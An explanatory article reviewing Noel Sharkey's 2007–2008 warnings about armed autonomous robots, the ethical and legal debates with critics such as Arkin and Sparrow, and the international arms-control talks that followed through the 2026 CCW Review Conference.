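# Noel Sharkey's 2007–2008 warnings about armed autonomous robots

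## What did Noel Sharkey predict in 2007 and 2008?

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist born in Belfast in 1948, was professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield when he began to warn, in 2007, that armies would soon field robots that decide for themselves whom to kill. Such robots are now called autonomous weapons. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human decision, though states have agreed no single definition. Over about sixteen months, Sharkey warned newspaper readers, fellow scientists and a military audience in London, and he called for international rules before the weapons arrived.

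Sharkey was already known to British television audiences as chief judge of *Robot Wars*, a BBC series in which home-built machines fought each other, and better known to academics for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples. He was new to ethics, and in an interview, *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, Sharkey (2010) recalled coming to the subject "through the backdoor". His television work led to a research-council fellowship for discussing science with the public, journalists began to ask him about military robots, and he started reading every US military plan for unmanned systems he could find. The push towards machines that apply lethal force on their own shocked him. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he learned of the threat early in 2007 and then spent six months on US Air Force plans. His first newspaper article on it came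 out that August.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify armed machines by a person's role in the "loop" from finding a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of lethal force. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine finds and attacks targets and no one can intervene.

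Sharkey's 2008 warnings mostly contrasted weapons that have a human in the loop with weapons that don't. He discussed the middle arrangement, a human "on" the loop, in a later book chapter, *Killing Made Easy*. There he quoted a 2009 US Air Force plan in which people would move from "in" to "on" the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. Sharkey noted in the same chapter that a drone operator's only role was sometimes to decide very quickly whether to veto a strike, yet he classed every armed drone then flying as a human-in-the-loop weapon.

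### The armed robots of the day

By early 2008 the United States had more than 4,000 robots on the ground in Iraq, most of them for bomb disposal and surveillance. Aircraft carried the weapons. The MQ-1 Predator had two Hellfire missiles, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, which joined it in October 2007, could carry up to fourteen. Crews flew them from consoles at an air base in Nevada. By Sharkey's figures, the Predator had logged 250,000 flight hours by June 2007 and added another 150,000 in the next fourteen months. These aircraft could navigate for themselves, but a person decided when to fire, so they were not what Sharkey was warning about. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a British campaigning group, he wrote that using them carried "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike".

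The ground robot SWORDS was a Talon bomb-disposal robot that the Massachusetts firm Foster-Miller had fitted with a machine gun. A soldier steered and fired it by remote control. In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send eighteen of them to Iraq that spring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. It sent three, in June 2007. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready*, published on Military.com in August 2007, mentioned no use in combat so far and said that 80 more robots were held up for lack of money.

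The three robots apparently never fired at anyone. In *Pandora's Box* (2010), the US Army officer Lisa Shay wrote that the trial stopped before the robots had fired a shot and that the Army never publicly explained exactly why. Accounts of the reason conflict. In *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, the defence journalist Stew Magnuson traced the trouble to a demonstration shortly before deployment, when one robot's chassis moved without a command. The commander in Iraq then used the three as fixed gun posts, weighed down with sandbags, and nobody ever built the other 80. Kevin Fahey, an Army official, said instead that a gun had moved when it should not have. The magazine Strange Horizons reported that Foster-Miller called this an urban legend and admitted only to three minor movement faults in earlier testing.

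Sharkey at first overstated the success of these machines. AFP's *Automated killer robots 'threat to humanity': expert* (2008) reported him as saying that the three "proved so successful that 80 more are on order", but the 80 had been waiting for funds since the previous summer. By December 2008 he was writing that there were no reports of SWORDS having killed anyone. One ground robot, the MARCbot, had been used to kill by then, though it was built for inspection. US soldiers had strapped mines to the small robot, which resembled a toy truck, and set them off beside insurgents hiding in alleys.

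### The statements in order

The series began on 18 August 2007 with a Guardian opinion article headlined "Robot wars are a reality". Times Higher Education later cited that headline and one other as proof that Sharkey was keen to catch people's attention. The magazine *Computer* published his piece for computing professionals the same year, and *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (Sharkey, 2011) lists it among his papers on the subject.

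The SGR article, published in winter 2008, is the fullest short statement of his case from the period. He wrote that fully autonomous robots that make their own decisions about lethality were "high on the US military agenda". He saw the start of an arms race and expected the weapons to arrive gradually: "We will get little warning of the deployment of autonomous robot weapons." He also argued that such robots were unfit to pick targets, partly because a robot might shoot a child who held out an ice cream to it.

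On 27 February 2008 Sharkey gave a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The university's press release, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), repeated the arms-race warning and added terrorism. Sharkey asked how soon terrorists would "get in on the act". He said that robot prices were falling, that amateurs could buy ready-made parts, and that a small drone with an autopilot and satellite guidance would cost about £250 to make. Reuters' *Killer robots pose threat* (2008) opened with the threat from militants. Sharkey told AFP that he worried more about the shift from semi-autonomous machines to independent ones. Times Higher Education covered the address the following week.

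In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, published in the July–August issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Sharkey (2008) examined the published US plans and wrote that the military might hand over lethal decisions "in the near- to mid-term future". This is the closest he comes to giving a date in any of these texts. Half of *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008), published in *Science* on 19 December, is about robots that mind children and old people. The other half restates his warning about military robots. All armed robots still had a human in the loop, he wrote, but there were plans for robots that would find and destroy targets without one.

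### What the plans contained and what he added

Much of the force of these texts comes from official documents, and it is easy to read the Pentagon's intentions as Sharkey's predictions. Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme, at an estimated $230 billion, included robots for air and ground. The Defense Department's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032* foresaw $4 billion of spending on unmanned technology by 2010 and more than $24 billion in total. (The Sheffield press release gave the roadmap's end date as 2013, which makes a 25-year plan look like a six-year one.)

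Most of this concerned vehicles without a driver or pilot, not weapons that fire without a human decision. The Predator was also unmanned, but a person decided when it fired. Sharkey also quoted advice from the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, that the Navy should "aggressively exploit" the benefits of autonomous vehicles, but the passage he quoted does not cover who decides to fire. John Canning, a naval engineer, had gone further and proposed that machines target other machines while people target people. His proposal still did not let a robot choose whom to kill, although Sharkey thought the distinction between targeting machines and targeting people would fail in practice.

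Sharkey inferred that the robots would have to act for themselves, because the Army wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large attack by many robots, and one soldier cannot steer several at once. This argument works well for driving and flying. It is weaker for shooting, since a soldier could leave the steering to the machines and still approve each shot, at least if the shots came slowly enough. In its 2009 plan, the Air Force expected advances in AI to let systems "make combat decisions" without necessarily needing human input. The plan, which came out after Sharkey's forecasts, partly addresses this weakness and is some evidence for his view of where the services were heading.

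Some people inside the services also resisted. *Killing Made Easy* quotes Colonel Lee Fetterman, who managed training and doctrine for Future Combat Systems: "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines." In Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots*, the missile specialist Dennis Gormley observed that Air Force officials tend to be slow to adopt technology that might make their pilots look obsolete.

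### Four forecasts

Without the official plans, four separate predictions remain.

1. Armies will take the human out of the loop. In the *Intelligent Systems* version the military "might allow autonomous unmanned systems to make their own lethality decisions", in the near to middle term. The forecast comes true if a state's forces use in combat a weapon that finds and attacks targets with nobody approving the individual strike and nobody able to call it off. If a supervisor could have stopped the weapon, the human was still on the loop and the forecast is only partly fulfilled. Sharkey set aside smart bombs and submunitions that rely on accurate human targeting, and the test has to do the same. The American BLU-108, for instance, already released four warheads that sought out hot objects such as vehicles, but only within a footprint of 820 feet that people had chosen. Counting it would make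 the prediction true before he made it.

2. An arms race will begin. The SGR article describes "a robot arms race that will be difficult to stop", and the horizon is the present: Sharkey thought he could see its first steps. His evidence was a list of countries. South Korea and Israel had armed robots guarding borders, and China, Russia and India were starting on unmanned combat aircraft, though the Pentagon admitted to being unsure what China was doing. A list like that shows many states buying similar equipment. For a race, states must be building autonomous weapons in answer to one another and speeding up as they do.

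3. Deployment will come piecemeal and with little warning. Sharkey gave no date. Since he had learned of the plans from published documents, "little warning" can only refer to the moment of use. Fulfilment would mean that autonomous attack arrives as an upgrade to equipment already in service, and that the public hears of it afterwards. He had a precedent. US military lawyers had cleared the Predator for surveillance and the Hellfire missile separately, and when the Air Force joined the two they held that the combination needed no new review. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who thought robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, also told AFP that the shift would be gradual.

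4. Cheap robots will become a standard terrorist weapon. The press release had them replacing the suicide bomber before long, and Reuters reported his belief that falling costs would "soon" make robots a realistic option for extremists. To AFP he said of such attacks, "I don't know why that has not happened already." One attack would not be enough. "Standard" implies that armed groups use robots routinely, and "replace" that they do so where they would once have sent a bomber. His £250 drone also muddies the forecast, because an aircraft that flies to coordinates somebody typed in has not selected a target. Cheap drones could spread among militants without a single autonomous weapon among them, so the two outcomes need separate verdicts.

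None of the four predictions gives a year. In the same AFP report, James Canton, the head of a forecasting firm, predicted that armies would deploy detachments of 150 soldiers and 2,000 robots within a decade, which could be checked in 2018. Sharkey set no such deadline, and in later years he continued to describe the change as close or already under way. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, described plans to remove the human as "well underway". In August 2009 he told Times Higher Education that the danger was "here today rather than in some distant future". Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, still found a person in the loop of every armed robot in use and still expected that to change soon. After four years, then, he did not consider the "near- to mid-term" over. The roadmap he was reading covered 25 years, which would give a generous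 outer limit of about 2032.

### The Register's ridicule

*AI prof*, an article on the British technology news site The Register, mocked the terrorism warning on the day of the RUSI address. It announced an "ATTACK OF THE ROBOT TERRORISTS" and suggested that the story might have come from a "robot-headline feedback loop", in which reporters and media professors such as Sharkey fed each other's appetite for headlines. It also objected that a £250 killer robot was just a toy aircraft with satellite navigation, a do-it-yourself cruise missile.

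The first objection has some merit. The university put "threat to humanity" in its headline, Sharkey used the same words to AFP, and his fellowship paid partly for talking to the public. But The Register added the vision of slaughter that could wipe out mankind. The Reuters report it was mocking doesn't mention this, and The Register's own article quotes Sharkey calling robots "dumb automatic machines". A professor's taste for publicity also doesn't affect what a militant group can build.

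The second objection is right about the category, for the reason given under the fourth forecast, but wrong if it means that nobody would try. Scientific American noted that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had reportedly flown unmanned aircraft across the Israeli border in 2004 and 2006. In *The Ultimate Terrorist Threat*, the security writer Bruce Schneier mocked the same idea in 2006 as a "movie-plot threat", but he also quoted a news report that armed groups had already made attempts. Hezbollah's aircraft probably came from Iran, however, so they are better evidence that a friendly state could supply such aircraft than that an amateur could build one from parts, as Sharkey suggested.

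Gormley made an engineering argument that The Register did not. He told Scientific American that converting a kit aeroplane to fly itself with several hundred pounds of explosive would take years of technically demanding work, and "I think that's beyond the capacity of any terrorist group." His estimate applies to a far bigger machine than Sharkey's, so it doesn't rule out an attack by a small drone with a small charge. But it does make "replace the suicide bomber" harder to believe. A bomber on foot or in a car can carry more explosive than a £250 drone and needs no autopilot. Scientific American likewise suggested that terrorists might have little interest in a weapon that killed fewer people than their existing methods.

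## Why did he think robots should not decide whom to kill, and what did critics reply?

Sharkey based his objection on the laws of war. An attacker must tell combatants from civilians, a duty known as discrimination or distinction. Under the rule of proportionality, the attacker must also hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. When someone breaks these rules, a court needs a person to hold responsible. Sharkey argued that a robot cannot tell combatants from civilians, judge proportionality or be held responsible. His critics mostly disputed whether later robots would necessarily share these limitations, and whether the limitations matter in every kind of battle.

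### Telling fighters from civilians

A robot's only information about the people in front of it comes from its sensors. Sharkey wrote in *Killing Made Easy* that cameras, infrared and lasers might show that something is a human being, "but not much else". Face-recognition programs existed in laboratories but worked badly on moving people, and British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

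Better sensors would not have been enough, because a robot also needs a definition of what its sensors should detect. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but must then define "civilian" for the computer. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves this to common sense. The 1977 protocol to it defines a civilian only by exclusion, as anyone outside certain categories of combatant. Sharkey concluded that the law contains no definition that anyone could turn into code.

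Insurgents wear no uniform, so a soldier facing them has to judge what people intend. Sharkey gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. In 2012 he added an existing weapon, the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that waits in the air over an area until it detects radar. It checks the signal against a database of friendly ones and dives on the source if there is no match. It can't tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or is on the roof of a school.

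The example of the girl with the ice cream combines several of these problems. She points it at the robot to offer it some, and the robot mostly has to recognise that the object is not a weapon, which was hard enough for a computer in 2008. The case is harder if she is carrying a real but unloaded rifle that somebody has forced her to carry. The robot can then identify the object correctly and still kill someone it should have spared. Recognising her as a child doesn't settle the matter, because some children do fight. The robot would also have to judge her purpose, which a human onlooker would have to read from her face, her movements and what is happening around her.

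The argument about definitions is weaker than it looks. Soldiers work from the same negative definition, and computers do not need a written one. Programs learn to recognise cows from labelled pictures, a method Sharkey knew from his own work on neural networks. Civilians are harder to label than cows, because somebody has to know who the person in the footage really was. Under the 1977 protocol, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A machine could follow that rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, but it might then hardly ever fire against insurgents.

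Some battlefields have no civilians. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) imagined an autonomous weapon attacking a tank formation in a remote desert, where it would not need to recognise a civilian. They argued that many such weapons would be unlawful only when misused, so the law does not support an outright ban. Sharkey had already conceded part of this in 2009, when he wrote that the law could treat robots restricted to a "kill box" like a bombing mission, and that against enemies in clearly marked uniforms the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombardment. He worried about robots leaving the box, since a mobile machine can travel as far as its fuel or battery lasts. Limits on area and time would largely address that worry.

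### Canning's bow and archer

The naval engineer John Canning tried to avoid the problem by having machines target other machines instead of people. His employer, a Navy weapons laboratory in Virginia, had been looking for a way to do this since September 2003. *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (Canning, 2009) reports that the laboratory invited government lawyers that month to discuss robots that could decide for themselves when to fire. Canning's 2006 slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, give the motive. A human who approves every shot is "welded" to one robot, which makes large numbers of armed robots slow and expensive to use.

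Canning therefore wanted robots to attack weapons autonomously, and to switch to remote control when the target was a person. The robot would first warn the enemy which weapon it was about to destroy, giving him a chance to drop it before he was killed for continuing to use it. Canning pointed to systems already in service, such as the Phalanx gun, which fires automatically at missiles approaching a ship. He wrote that each targets "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", though people may still die as a secondary result.

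Sharkey answered Canning with the ice cream story. He also argued that in most circumstances a robot can't pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person using it, and that it may fail to recognize a weapon at all. He expected enemies to put weapons on the roofs of schools and hospitals to draw fire. Canning had anticipated trickery and wanted robots to record their sensor data as evidence of the enemy's guilt. That evidence would help the robot's owner after an attack, but it wouldn't protect the people in the building.

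Sharkey's reply works against targeting the bow but much less well against targeting the arrow, because a rifle in use nearly always has someone next to it and a missile in flight does not. Canning's slides also quote a US Air Force lawyer who saw no legal difference, in many situations, between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. But that person still has to be a lawful target. A shepherd's rifle isn't a military objective, so the robot would have to recognize that the person holding it is a shepherd, which is the kind of judgment Canning wanted to avoid.

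### Weighing deaths against advantage

Even a robot that could perfectly tell fighters from civilians would have to decide whether killing one fighter justifies the deaths of civilians nearby, and there is no legal unit for measuring either side. Sharkey asked what value anyone could assign to killing an insurgent relative to the life of a child. The calculation would also have to allow for bad intelligence. During the Vietnam War, for example, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to erase gambling debts or end family quarrels.

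In 2012 Sharkey split the question into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and the US military already had software for this, called Bugsplat. He gave the example of a strike near a school with 200 children, where the right software might limit the deaths to fifty. The hard part is deciding whether to strike at all, which he wanted to leave to commanders with experience, knowledge of the situation and responsibility for the result.

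But if no measure of proportionality exists, commanders don't have one either. Sharkey himself called proportionality calculations impossible and noted that commanders make such decisions almost daily by subjective judgement. The lack of a measure therefore can't be what separates people from machines. His stronger point was that people, who also make errors, can be held accountable for them, so the proportionality argument depends heavily on the one about accountability.

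### Who answers for the deaths?

A court can't punish a robot. Its owner could switch it off, but it would care no more than a washing machine would, as Sharkey put it. Many people could be responsible for what the robot does, from the manufacturer and the programmer to the generals and the operator, and each can blame another. Someone could also claim that the machine had been damaged or that an enemy had tampered with it.

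Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, had already worked out a more careful version of the argument. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is not a mistake, because the AI understands the situation and has reasons for acting, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow then asks who is responsible for the war crime.

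The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. A system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that a shell may miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible. The machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer, and suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of sparing people from war.

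Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't control them but who can't be blamed for what they do. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

The argument does not fit the robots Sharkey warned about very well. Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Sharkey's SGR article described the robots as "not bright enough to be called stupid". By Sparrow's reasoning, an officer who sends a stupid machine into a town is responsible for what it does there. Sharkey makes the more practical point that it would be hard to establish who was at fault after a disaster. That is a real difficulty, but governments could reduce it by naming a responsible officer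 in advance. A legal proposal for "war torts" would make the state itself liable for serious violations.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thought the accountability objection was overrated. They argued that trials after the event are one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey answered that without accountability, many more civilians could be in danger.

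An obvious remedy is to have a person approve every shot. Sparrow thought this would work in the short to medium term, but he expected combat to later become too fast for human decisions and enemies to attack the communications link. He also noted that approval is a weaker safeguard when a pilot sees only icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist, thought the comparison with human soldiers favoured robots. His *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, published in 2009, starts with how soldiers behave under fear, anger and the desire for revenge. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It also needn't ignore information that contradicts its expectations, a human failing that may partly explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin claimed that robots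 could "ultimately" behave more humanely than people, and he stressed that word.

Later evidence supports Arkin's point about human error. The research organisation CNA (2018) found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, an error like the one in Sharkey's ice cream story, but made by humans. A robot without anger could also fail to see and understand what was happening, and make the same mistake. The figures therefore support Arkin's case for robots only if machines become better than people at identifying targets.

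He called his software an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the program that controls the robot and the hardware that fires. When the control program generates a command to attack, the governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is close to a hospital". It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. The robot holds fire if any prohibition applies or if no order requires the attack.

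The last step deals with proportionality. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. It then checks a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for five levels of military necessity, from none at the lowest level to a lot at the highest.

Arkin and his colleagues tried this in a simulator, with an unmanned aircraft that attacked any enemy it had identified unless the governor stopped it. When enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another test, the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might kill the people in a parked taxi.

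The design left the two hardest problems, identifying combatants and judging proportionality, to be solved outside it. Every target reached the governor already labelled as combatant or noncombatant, with a number for how certain the label was. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate discrimination was a major assumption of the research. The table of acceptable damage was hypothetical. In a real mission, a person would have to fill it in, judging proportionality in advance and without seeing the particular case.

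Sharkey stressed that the governor had no sensors of its own and relied entirely on systems that others had yet to develop. Arkin had himself acknowledged "daunting problems" in his 2007 report and said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. Schneier reproduced the report's conclusions in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. In his final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin stated that the project had met all its goals. Those goals were an opinion survey and the software, and did not include a system for recognising targets.

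Sharkey also objected to describing robots in terms of human emotions. Arkin had proposed to give robots "guilt", a number that rises with each perceived violation until, past a threshold, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and warned that such words would mislead politicians and generals. The warning is sensible, since 40% of the people in Arkin's survey held an autonomous robot itself responsible for its errors to a significant or very significant extent. But an automatic cut-out could save lives whatever it is called, and Sharkey conceded in *Killing Made Easy* that the real value of the work would lie in safety constraints that reduce civilian casualties.

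Sharkey and Arkin were still arguing years later. Arkin said that banning the robots outright, before anyone had studied whether they could lower civilian casualties, would be "a disservice" to the people whom human soldiers slaughter. In *Robot warriors*, Sharkey replied that Arkin's was a paper project that had ended in 2009 with no further results. Arkin therefore hadn't proved his case, though he could still have been right.

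### The fifty-year estimate

In August 2009, Sharkey told a gathering in London that robots able to tell friend from foe were at least 50 years away, Hartley reported in *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*. In an article from the same year, Sharkey expected that for the next 25 years robots could at best sense a target, without being able to tell an innocent person from a combatant. By 2012 he thought robots might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspected that no computer would ever match human judgement at this task. The two 2009 forecasts run until about 2059 and 2034, respectively, so neither has expired.

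Scientific American noted in 2008 that computers still could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. Today's AI models describe ordinary photographs in full sentences and would normally recognise both the child and the ice cream. Progress has been uneven. As late as 2019, vision software that recognised an upright school bus could fail when the bus lay on its side, and overturned vehicles are common on battlefields. But better training can reduce mistakes of this kind, so they are a poor basis for a case against autonomous weapons. A machine can also learn to recognise tanks and missile launchers by their distinctive shapes, without judging anybody's intentions.

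Even a perfect camera would show no difference between two men walking along a road with identical rifles, one to guard his sheep and the other to join an ambush. A person's legal status can also change within a day, because a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack only while he takes part.

Soldiers deal with this through context, such as which house a man came out of or how he reacts to a warning. A machine could use many of the same clues, and current AI models can make sensible guesses about what people in a scene are trying to do. Sharkey's suspicion that the problem is beyond computers therefore looks less plausible than it did in 2012. But good guesses about ordinary photographs are weak evidence of how a machine would perform in war, where images may be poor and people have every reason to deceive it. Better evidence would come from showing soldiers and machines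 the same battlefield footage and comparing their errors, which object-recognition scores can't replace. The estimate of "at least 50 years" looks too pessimistic for vehicles and uniformed troops, but whether it is too pessimistic for insurgents is an open question.

Sharkey's arguments about sensors and definitions have therefore weakened the most. The claim that proportionality needs a formula has also weakened, since AI models can now weigh considerations expressed in words, much as a commander does, though this doesn't oblige anyone to trust their answers. Sparrow's argument becomes stronger as machines improve, because a more capable machine makes more of the choices itself. Sharkey's worry that wars become easier to start when a country loses fewer soldiers also becomes stronger, but it applies just as much to remotely piloted drones.

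Sharkey (2018) wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* that delegating the decision to kill "crosses a fundamental moral line". This objection applies however well the robot performs. In 2008 he had asked for a ban only until robots could comply with the laws of war, a condition that a good enough robot could have met. If machines one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who holds to the later objection will have to accept the additional civilian deaths that come from using soldiers.

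## What came of his call for international controls?

Sharkey's demands became stricter over time. In the Guardian article of August 2007 he asked for international legislation and a code of ethics for robots at war, without saying what the legislation should forbid. In 2008 he wanted a ban until robots could comply with the laws of war. By 2012, writing in the Red Cross's academic journal, he was calling for a ban on lethal targeting by robots that roam freely, and he has since supported a permanent treaty.

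He also came to define human control more strictly. In his 2018 guidelines, Sharkey listed five levels of control, from a person who chooses the target and starts the attack to a program that does both. He rejected the last three, including the usual "human in the loop" arrangement, in which a person approves a target the program has picked. Sharkey thought people in this position tend to accept whatever the computer proposes.

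### ICRAC and the campaign

In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield with the German physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. In their founding statement, they called for urgent discussion of an arms control regime for military robots. The first proposal for discussion was a ban on armed autonomous systems, on the principle that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. They also wanted limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled machines, no nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles and no robot weapons in space. Later campaigners mostly dropped these other proposals and concentrated on autonomy.

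Larger organisations took on the worldwide campaign that four academics could not run. Non-governmental groups agreed in New York in October 2012 to form a coalition, and launched it in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch coordinated it. ICRAC sat on the steering committee and provided technical expertise, and Sharkey often spoke for the campaign in the press. In 2013 ICRAC also collected signatures from more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and roboticists in support of a ban. Sharkey and Arkin argued the two sides at diplomats' first UN meeting on the subject in May 2014.

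It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Sharkey. He warned about armed autonomous robots years before the large organisations did, and Human Rights Watch quoted him in its first report on the subject. But some of the coalition's members had already helped win treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, and they had the staff and diplomatic contacts that ICRAC lacked.

### Two documents from November 2012

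That first report, *Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, came out on 19 November 2012. It recommended a binding international treaty and national laws to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that it made no real difference.

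Two days later the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not define "appropriate". Senior officials had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks were exempt, provided they did not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

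The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, though some readers thought it did. It allows a weapon with the human out of the loop if the right officials approve it. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, keeping the phrase about human judgment and the double review. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help officials with the reviews. The American policy therefore regulates who may approve an autonomous weapon and stops short of the ban that Human Rights Watch wanted.

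### Twelve years of talks

Governments took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, whose five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 led to a standing group of government experts. In 2023 the parties told this group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts could discuss what a treaty might contain, but the parties had not agreed to make one.

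The work was slow, and some of the formal meetings were very short. The meeting that scheduled the 2026 sessions lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by the following August.

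Votes in the UN General Assembly were more lopsided, partly because they are not binding. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in its disarmament committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", five voted against and nine abstained. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had not been among the three opponents of a similar resolution in December 2024.

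The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" may also be a set of voluntary guidelines. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states asked for binding law during the conference in November, which is a better measure of that support.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the parties had to use their Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to decide what came next. Hale (2026) reported in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of the year.

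In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed that an expert group negotiate a sixth protocol over 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft the same year. The proposal did not specify which weapons to prohibit, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee concerned, then offered a slower timetable, with fifteen days of negotiation each in 2027 and 2028.

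Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the talks. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers, and Russia kept observers out, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that delegations continued informally to get around the Russian veto.

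A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted the faster one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of what happened to the text after that. Magnus Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account of the closed meetings rest on what delegates said in the corridors. But the outcome he describes matches the news agencies' reports.

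| Time | What the draft contained |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiation of a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiation of a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol, later without that presumption |
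| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiation of "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. The parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The parties have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

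The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any party can block one. That rule alone would explain a deadlock, but the majority kept giving way because it had more to lose if the conference failed. Without a decision, supporters of a treaty would have had no mandate for further work, an outcome Russia could easily accept. Stanciuc reported that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico the countries seeking rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Each concession was therefore rational on its own, but together the concessions removed most of what those countries had come for.

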